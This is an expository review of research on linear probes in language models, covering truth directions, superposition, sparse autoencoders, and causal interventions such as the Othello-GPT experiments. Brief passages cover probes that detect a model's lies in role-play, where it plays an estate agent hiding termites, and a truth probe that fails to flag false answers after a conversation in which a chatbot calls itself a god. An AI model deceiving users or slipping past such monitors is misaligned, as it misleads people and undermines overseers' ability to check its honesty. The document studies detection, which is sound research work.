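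They suspected that a probe might detect what they called "close association" instead of truth. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can score well by detecting either truth or association. The probability a model assigns to a statement is also an unreliable sign of truth. Under the largest model, it correlated with truth at 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

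In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions from false to true for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and aligned in still later ones. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in that model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons and their opposites classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false, so the truth probes must have been detecting something besides how likely the text was.

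Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave the failure on negation a simple algebraic form. They approximated the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Among affirmative statements, the vector t_P points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

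With affirmative statements alone, the two vectors always appear as the sum t_G + t_P, and a probe has no way to separate them. Suppose it uses exactly this sum as its direction. Its score on a negated statement, measured from the topic average, is then

τ·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negations, though with a smaller margin. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it gets the answers backwards.

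All three cases could occur within one model, at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. Its probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards on statements like those they were fitted on, so these scores could not be used to tell which layers would transfer to negated statements. On negated statements, the probes' AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers.

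Bürger and colleagues fitted the direction t_G on both affirmative and negated statements, and it separated true from false with an AUC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B. They built a classifier from t_G and a second direction that detects negation, and compared it with logistic regression trained on the same kinds of statement. On topics left out of training, the two were about equally accurate (93.9% for their classifier and 94.6% for logistic regression).

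They then applied both to role-play, in which the model might play, for example, an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. One of them sorted 104 replies by hand into clear lies and clearly truthful answers. On these replies, the new classifier scored 93.8% and logistic regression 79%. Logistic regression also varied much more from one random training sample to another. The test set is small, but the gap is about 15 points between two probes that had seemed equally good after an earlier shift in the data.

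Marks and Tegmark had described one way logistic regression can go wrong. If the directions for truth and some other feature are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to cancel the other feature's influence. This helps on data like the training data but moves the probe away from the truth direction. They proposed using the difference between the average activations for true and false statements instead. In the role-play test, this simpler probe reached 90.5% with a fitted threshold.

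### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

These are all transfer tests. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead used retraining tests to check whether the representation of truth itself survives a change of wording. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained and tested new probes on the activations of ten models.

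They measured how unfamiliar the wording was to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/20 per token. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, phrases that were rare in those data tended to have high perplexity.

On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B easily separated true from false statements in their original wording, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for small neural network probes. The decline also appeared on the other datasets, but its size depended heavily on the model. For the neural network probes, the slope was −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study.

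Negation barely affected the neural network probes' performance once they were retrained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not from the representation. Translation had the opposite pattern, lowering the AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity therefore only partly predicts which changes will harm a probe's performance.

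A retrained probe can still miss information in the model. Haller and colleagues tried several layers but read only the last token of each statement, and changes to word order or punctuation may move the information elsewhere. However, they also gave the models six worked examples, asked whether each statement was true, and scored the probabilities of "true" and "false". For Llama 3.1 8B on the simplest dataset, this measure of the model's own answers fell even faster than the probes' performance, with a slope of −0.64.

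Good benchmark performance did not make the representation more robust. Separability started higher on the questions a model had answered correctly in their original form from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but it declined at about the same rate as on the full set. Familiarity with a topic did not explain the differences between topics either. Sociology and marketing were fairly robust, but high-school world history started with a high AUC and dropped steeply.

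*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) perturbed truth probes with unfamiliar invented statements or familiar fictional ones. Almost always, fewer than 10% of earlier verdicts were retracted. On two of the three datasets, unfamiliar statements often caused more instability than fictional ones. Haller and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but the two measures are too different to compare its size.

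### Truth probes during a conversation

The wording of a question can stay the same while the text before it changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", appended either "Yes" or "No", and read the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the answer. They fitted logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers, and summarised its performance as

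margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe has the answers the wrong way round overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers as examples. The margin went from clearly positive to negative. The probe may have learned which answer was appropriate to give, which in ordinary use is also the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that worked with and without the instruction.

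The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, which came from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and Lampinen and colleagues simply placed them in its context as though it had. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

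| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than the consciousness results, because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute. They count against using such a probe as a monitor. The probe classed false answers as factual in the same context in which the model had begun to give them, so it would not have flagged them.

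Lampinen and colleagues think the representation follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's underlying knowledge need not have changed. When they gave the model a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. A conversation that Gemma took part in gave results similar to the replayed one. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. They tested only a few conversations. Because they read the activations after the answer had been supplied, they also could not check whether the probed direction affects what the model says.

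### Superposition

A probe can also fail when the context is constant and every concept keeps its own direction. Suppose the activations are y = Wz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of W is one concept's direction. The concepts are then linearly encoded, but they are linearly recoverable only if each one can be computed as a weighted sum of the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often treat linear encoding and linear recoverability as the same. The two can differ whenever there are more concepts than dimensions.

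For example, a model might represent three concepts with two activations, x and y. Concept A points along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.707, 0.707). Each concept is either present or absent, and (x, y) is the sum of the directions of those present.

| Concepts present | (x, y) | Is x above 0.5? | x − 0.5y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | no | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | yes | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | no | −0.5 |
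| A and B | (1, 1) | yes | 0.5 |
| C | (0.707, 0.707) | yes (wrong) | 0.35 |
| A and C | (1.707, 0.707) | yes | 1.35 |
| B and C | (0.707, 1.707) | yes (wrong) | −0.15 |
| A, B and C | (1.707, 1.707) | yes | 0.85 |

A probe for A trained without C is fitted to only the first four rows. The rule that separates them by the widest margin is "x above 0.5". Because C adds 0.707 to x, this rule wrongly detects A when C is present alone or with B. The rule "x − 0.5y above 0.43" is right in all eight rows, including the four in the training data. But it passes within about 0.06 of the nearest training point, compared with 0.5 for the simpler rule, so training for the widest margin favours the simpler rule.

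C is harder to detect. Its four points form a square whose corners have coordinates of 0.707 or 1.707, and the point for A and B together, (1, 1), lies inside that square. Any linear rule that accepts all four corners also accepts every point inside the square, so no linear probe can detect C in every case, however much data it gets. A nonlinear rule can, because all eight points are different. If at most one concept is present at a time, the linear rule "x + y above 1.2" is enough. Whether a concept is linearly recoverable therefore depends on how many others can be active at the same time.

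Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need to recover concepts. With n concepts, at most k of them active at once, nonlinear methods need on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions, while linear methods need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(n/k) to keep the error small. For a million concepts with 100 active, these formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. Many language models have around 4,000, which falls between the two.

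Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements scale but are not actual thresholds. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the proof of the linear bound covers only cases where k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts, which is about 14 for a million concepts.

The linear bound also applies to recovering the values of all concepts for every permitted combination, whereas most probes only have to decide whether one concept is present. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses random directions read by a single layer of thresholds, where the number of dimensions needed grows like k·log k. With 100 active concepts out of 100 million, its formula gives roughly 8,300 dimensions. So superposition may hinder ordinary probes less than the figure of 20,000 suggests, at least if the concepts' directions resemble random ones.

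### Held-out combinations and sparse autoencoders

To test recovery after a shift, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated data with known concepts and withheld some combinations from training. For example, training might include concept 1 with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The task was to tell whether the first concept's value was above 0.5. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches separately for each input for a short list of concepts that explains its activations, by minimising

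½|y − Wh|² + λ·(sum of the absolute values in h)

Here h is the estimate of z, and λ sets how strongly the search favours short lists. A simple classifier then made the prediction from h.

When given the true directions W, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The classifier was still trained on the restricted combinations, so the narrow training set alone does not explain the linear probe's lower score. When sparse coding had to learn the directions from data, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more concepts, it learned poor directions and scored lower than the probe.

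Interpretability researchers more often use sparse autoencoders for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, called latents. It learns a dictionary of directions, one for each latent, and an encoder that picks the active latents in a single pass. In these experiments, sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the raw activations.

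The directions in the learned dictionary were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept that dictionary but replaced the encoder, which is tuned to the combinations seen in training, with the input-by-input search, and recovery hardly improved. More training data didn't solve the problem either, although sparse coding that learned its own dictionary for 100 concepts improved greatly with about 1,000 examples.

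In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already obtained a negative result on real models. They compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with probes on raw activations across 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For eight of the tasks they also had shifted test data, such as translations, altered names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Plain logistic regression on raw activations often transferred better to this data than probes on the latents, even though the latents might have been expected to transfer better because each is supposed to represent one meaningful concept.

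One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in other languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", had been too general. The researchers also removed latents that looked irrelevant to the task, in case the probe was relying on them. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

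Nuisances did appear in other tasks. In one that asked whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 while responding mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The readable latents made this easy to spot, but a plain probe run over ordinary text also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the problem could have been found without a sparse autoencoder.

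Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such failures reflect badly learned dictionaries and are not evidence against superposition. Their simulations support this, but their tests on real models used only familiar kinds of data. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, plain probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so we don't know how often superposition causes probes to fail in real language models.

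### How far varied training data help

All these failures may have occurred because the probes' training data were too narrow. In the example with three concepts, adding C alone to the training data would rule out "x above 0.5". Adding negated statements helped the truth probes in the same way, and the benefits extended beyond negation. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on English statements with and without "not", and it also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations with a loss of only a few percentage points.

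This remedy works when the experimenter can identify the nuisance feature and find data in which it is no longer correlated with the label. Lampinen and colleagues did this for opposite day, but their probe still failed in the next kind of context. More varied data also can't help where no linear rule fits all the data, as with concept C, or where the model no longer separates true from false, as with some of the rewordings that Haller and colleagues tried. A probe may also find features specific to one topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both of their truth directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

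*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain both general and domain-specific truth directions, which would explain why some studies find broad transfer and others find dramatic failures. The similarity between probe directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted how well a probe would transfer, with an R² of at least 0.95. However, predicting transfer to a new domain this way requires a probe fitted on that domain, which needs the labelled data that a transferable probe was meant to make unnecessary.

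Its general directions detected falsehoods in many domains, but the domain-specific ones changed the model's output more effectively. The paper suggests that a general probe may combine several specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

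## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can keep working on new data even when the model doesn't use the property the probe reads. For example, when the two-number network's readout used only colour, shape had no effect on its output. Researchers test whether a real model uses a property by intervening on the model's activations.

### Removing and replacing a property

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, a forerunner of the current method, in 2021. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech to the activations of the language model BERT and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer recover the property. Then they ran the rest of the model and measured how much worse it had become at predicting missing words. Since removing any directions does some damage, they also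 removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property harmed the model's predictions.

Removal can show that a model needs something in those directions, but not that the output follows the property's value. Later experiments therefore replace the value with one from another input:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction u.
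2. Run the model on an input s and on a second input s′, the donor, and record the activations h(s) and h(s′) at the same layer.
3. Replace the part of h(s) that lies along u with the donor's: h_new = h(s) + (u·h(s′) − u·h(s))·u
4. Finish the forward pass from h_new and compare the output with the original one.
5. Repeat with a random direction in place of u, to see how much the output changes under any edit of this kind.

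Suppose the two-number network represents a blue circle as (−1, −2) and the donor, a red square, as (1, 2). Replacing the circle's component along the shape direction, u = (1, 0), with the donor's gives new activations of (1, −2). If the readout uses only colour, its score stays at −2, correctly indicating that the network ignores shape.

But the "shape" probe that learned from red squares and blue circles had weights proportional to (1, 2). A swap along that direction moves the activations to (1, 2), and the answer changes to "square". The experimenter would conclude that the network uses shape, although the answer changed because the edit changed colour. If a probe mixes up two features, so will an intervention that uses it, and comparing the intervention with one along a random direction will not reveal this.

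### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions of this kind are on Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many earlier moves elsewhere on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model with eight layers and 512 activations per layer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, and the training data contained neither the rules nor the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for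 memorisation, they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, whose error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about a quarter on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

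A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the representation was linear after all. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, linear probes were 99.6% accurate on the same model, compared with 75% for black and white.

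Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let m be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The model encodes r = m·c, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has r = +1 on black's turns and r = −1 on white's, so over a whole game r alone gives almost no information about colour. Recovering the colour requires the product m·r, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute but a linear probe cannot. The model plays both sides by the same rules, so "mine" and "yours" are more convenient variables for it than black and white, but at first nobody thought to probe for them.

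The control for this result is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network, which is worse than guessing the most common state of each square (61.8%). Li and colleagues obtained about 73% from an untrained network with the black and white labels. Both baselines are far below the trained network's 99.6%, so there is little doubt that training produced most of the structure.

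### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues took a position, chose one square, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe's output for that square changed to a different state. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared those with the model's N most probable moves after the edit, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. Both sets have N moves, so each illegal move included means a legal one is missed, and every wrong move counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

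Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. They could erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracted it to undo a flip.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
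|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one square, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change one square, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The middle column scores the model's unedited predictions against the edited board, and neither group used a random direction as a comparison. But it is hard to see how a random disturbance could produce almost exactly the right set of new moves in a thousand different positions. This result is much stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe reads than a change in the output alone would be.

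The unreachable boards are the most interesting case for generalisation, because no legal game leads to them and they can't have appeared in training. The model still picked the right moves, so its rule for getting from a board to legal moves works beyond the training distribution. However, the experimenters wrote these boards directly into the activations. In an unusual game, the model would first have to compute the board from the moves, and these edits don't test that step.

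Edits at a single layer often failed. In one case, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer and the next layer restored the original, so they edited every layer from the fourth onwards. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written by earlier ones, or that the network repairs its own computation after damage.

Edits can also show which parts of the board matter. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's chosen move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

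### More than one route to a move

If the model always worked out its moves from the board, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying the board probes and the model's own output layer to every layer. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and more often so towards the end. The result held when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

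They suspect that the model has a simpler method for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation in the second half of games still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the output depends on that representation even when the model seems to have another way of finding moves. An intervention shows that the board representation affects the output, but the model may also use other methods, and a change in the data could affect each of them differently.

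*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar qualification for a range of smaller Othello models. Even a one-layer model encoded information about the board linearly, but the models used this information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, studied the same question in seven language models, including GPT-2, BART, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was roughly 3% to 6%.

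Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of fitting probes. They fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured how well the two then matched. For GPT-2 and BART on random games, the average cosine similarity was 0.93. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes.

That seems too generous, because similarity between representations does not show that a model uses them. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. GPT-2 still predicted illegal moves 27% of the time and BART 32%, yet their representations were very similar. Two networks that process the same moves may also match because both keep a record of those moves, whether or not they compute the board. Yuan and Søgaard do add evidence that many architectures can learn the game.

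### Simulators of video games

Unlike Othello-GPT, which never sees a board, the two models examined in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) learn to simulate Atari games from images. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. In Pong, a simpler game, the R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models.

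Probes for the paddle's position had an R² above 0.99 in both models, but a linear probe on the raw pixels did just as well. The ball is a better test because the pixel probe had a negative R² for it. In IRIS, though, the component that turns images into tokens already reached 0.83 for the ball, so the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02.

Zhang then added multiples of the probe directions to the activations in one layer of IRIS while it simulated Breakout. The correlation between the size of the edit and the change in the predictions was 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

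The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang measured the change using KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's size in any direction that affects the output. Evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. A random direction with a tiny effect could therefore have produced the same figure, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions for these edits.

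Edits along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as equally large edits along the ball directions. But none of these scores shows whether the simulated ball or paddle moved to where the edit specified, unlike the Othello scores, which showed the equivalent for legal moves. Zhang reports the edits only for IRIS on Breakout, so the results on DIAMOND and Pong are evidence only that the information can be decoded.

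### Energy that a pendulum model may not need

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, a preprint, argue that a quantity can be perfectly decodable and have no role in the model's predictions. They trained small networks to predict the next state of a physical system and probed them for conserved quantities, which stay constant as the system moves. Their main example is a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω. Its energy is

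½ω² − g·cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. The network receives θ and ω and has to predict their values a moment later. It can do this without computing the energy. A probe may still recover the energy, just as probes recovered coordinates from the random networks of Kutluozen and colleagues.

The probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then swapped values along the energy direction between pairs of states, following the procedure above, and computed

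τ = correlation between the change in the output and the donor's energy minus the original energy

τ was −0.01 for next-state prediction, so they call the energy direction inert. They then trained a small additional readout on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum swings, which depends on its energy. Swaps along the energy direction changed this readout's output with a τ of 0.97.

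They found the same pattern in several other small systems and in Poseidon-B, a model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters. A probe could read kinetic energy from Poseidon-B's activations with an R² of 0.92. Swapping activations along the probe's direction gave a τ of 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a head trained to output the energy.

The swap shows that a new readout can use the information, but it does not show whether the original model uses it. The experimenters trained the head to output the quantity, so we should expect its output to depend on a direction that encodes that quantity. The head's score also depends on how it is estimated. A more conservative method gave 0.17 for the pendulum instead of 0.97.

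The "unused" half has a less obvious problem. Liao and Cao describe the next-state output in τ as the prediction projected onto a single coordinate. Suppose that coordinate is angular velocity. A pendulum swinging left has the same energy as one swinging right at the same speed and angle, so energy and angular velocity are uncorrelated in balanced data. Replacing all of the activations with the donor's would then change the prediction completely, but τ would still be about zero. It would be safer to calculate the energy of the predicted state and check whether it moves towards the donor's.

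The same concern applies to the paper's general rule that swaps are inert when a quantity has no linear relation to the output. The rule may reflect a property of τ more than of the networks. It also rests partly on a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring, but no correlation can be below −1, and elsewhere the paper gives −0.69 for the same case. For a vibrating wave, a table lists energy as decodable with an R² of 0.99, but the text gives only 0.13 for the next-state network.

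### Twelve models with the same probe score

Liao and Cao also tested whether a model's use of a decodable quantity predicts its behaviour after a distribution shift. They trained twelve models on a task with a shortcut. In all twelve, the task-relevant quantity was decodable with an R² of 1.00. After the shift, six models had an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six had 1.00.

The predictor was the "deployment gap", which is τ for the specially trained head minus τ for the model's own output. The gap was about −0.13 in the models that failed and 0.66 in those that succeeded, and its correlation with accuracy across the twelve models was 0.97.

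That correlation is less informative than one across twelve models would usually be, because the models fall into two tight clusters of six. Clusters like these produce a correlation close to 1 or −1 whatever the pattern within each one. The result therefore shows only that the gap differed between the two groups, and many other measures might have separated them too. We don't know whether the gap could rank models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

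It is also unclear what the gap measures. For the pendulum, Liao and Cao interpret a large gap as a sign that the model represents energy without using it, but for the twelve models they interpret it as a sign that the model does use the quantity. The paper gives too little detail about the shortcut task to settle which interpretation applies.

The plain accuracy figures don't depend on any of this. They show models that a probe cannot tell apart behaving in opposite ways after a shift. The evidence that an intervention can tell them apart in advance is promising but limited, and most of the networks had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

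### How interventions can mislead

An edit may have no effect because the network holds several copies of the same information. Suppose three activations all encode shape and the readout takes their median. Changing one of them leaves the answer as it was, although the answer depends entirely on shape. Liao and Cao saw something like this when they varied the number of hidden units in the pendulum network and swapped a single direction:

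| Hidden units | R² of the energy probe | τ for the head trained on energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

We know that the head uses information about energy, because its task requires it. Yet τ was only 0.19 in the widest network, which might be mistaken for weak use or none if the model's task were unknown. Liao and Cao attribute the decline to redundant copies and treat their positive values as lower bounds. By the same reasoning, a value near zero does not prove that a model ignores a property. However, Liao and Cao repeated the next-state test on up to 16 directions at once and again found no effect, which makes hidden copies a less likely explanation for that result. Editing several layers, as in the Othello experiments, can also reach copies that a single edit would miss.

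The opposite error occurs when an edit changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose the coloured-shapes network also has a third, spare number that is zero for every ordinary picture, and the readout is colour plus three times this number. The network then classifies ordinary pictures by colour alone. A blue circle is at (−1, −2, 0) and scores −2, so the answer is "circle".

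We now swap in the value from a red square, at (1, 2, 0), along a direction that mixes shape and the spare number equally. The new activations are (0, −2, 1) and the score is −2 + 3 = 1, so the answer becomes "square". The direction works as a probe for shape because the spare number is always zero on real pictures. The edit also has the effect one would expect if the network used shape. But it works only by giving the spare number a value it never has on real pictures, and the network will still misclassify every red circle.

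One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the readout and repeat the swap. In this example, that leaves only the spare number, which is zero in both pictures, so the swap does nothing and the apparent use of shape disappears. This kind of error is most likely when researchers search for the direction whose edits change the output most, because such a search will find dormant pathways if there are any. It is less likely for the Othello directions, which came from probes fitted without reference to the model's moves.

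Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, arguing that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad because sensible explanations of a network can also meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups mostly disagree about how often illusions occur and how to recognise them. Neither disputes the arithmetic of the example, so an edit that works is better evidence when the edited activations resemble ones that real inputs produce.

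### Maps learned from a prompt

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a structure it has encoded, without editing anything, by giving it a task that requires that structure. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, with structure that models pick up from a prompt. They assigned an unrelated word to each square of a grid, took a random walk over the grid, and gave the model the list of words along the walk. Consecutive words come from neighbouring squares, so the list contains enough information to work out the grid.

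Lepori and colleagues studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B, all with open weights. As the walk got longer, the activations for the words generally came to resemble the grid. To measure this resemblance, the researchers averaged each word's recent activations and correlated the distances between these averages with the distances between the words' squares.

The models could continue the walk with a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The activations for the words matched the grid about equally well in both cases, if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

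In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to give the partner of a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models were about 40% accurate for rules of one or two steps. They did worse on the 5-by-5 grid.

How good a score of 40% is depends on the rule. For one-step rules, the right answer is always a word that appeared next to the given word during the walk. Guessing among those neighbours scores 33.3% on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid, so 40% is little better than a guess. For two-step rules, that strategy fails because the right answer is never a neighbour. Choosing at random among the 16 words of the 4-by-4 grid would score about 6%, so a score of 40% suggests that the models made some use of the grid.

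When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rules were not the main difficulty. Neither longer walks nor solved examples of the whole task helped.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. Their measurements also suggest a more specific explanation, that the map was degraded at the point in the prompt where the model needed it. When the words reappeared in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the grid less well than during the walk. A probe applied only to the walk would not have detected this drop.

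The map may also be partly a by-product of prediction. Words that occur side by side could develop similar activations because each picks up information from its neighbours, much as the circle of months arises from word statistics. That would produce a grid in the activations even if the model had no mechanism for counting two squares down.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better in some settings. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when given an explicit description of the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid helped but did not solve the problem.

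Limiting written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, but switching it off sometimes raised Flash's. Nobody outside the companies can read these models' activations, so the experiment cannot show whether the models failed to encode the grid or encoded it but failed to use it. All four models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so current systems may not show the same collapse on grids.

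## Tests of learned world models outside the training data

Lepori and colleagues judged the models' maps by what the models could do with them, a method that requires no access to activations. Two years earlier, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues had turned this idea into a general test. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. The test is based on a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. It checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different sets of continuations after two that lead to different states.

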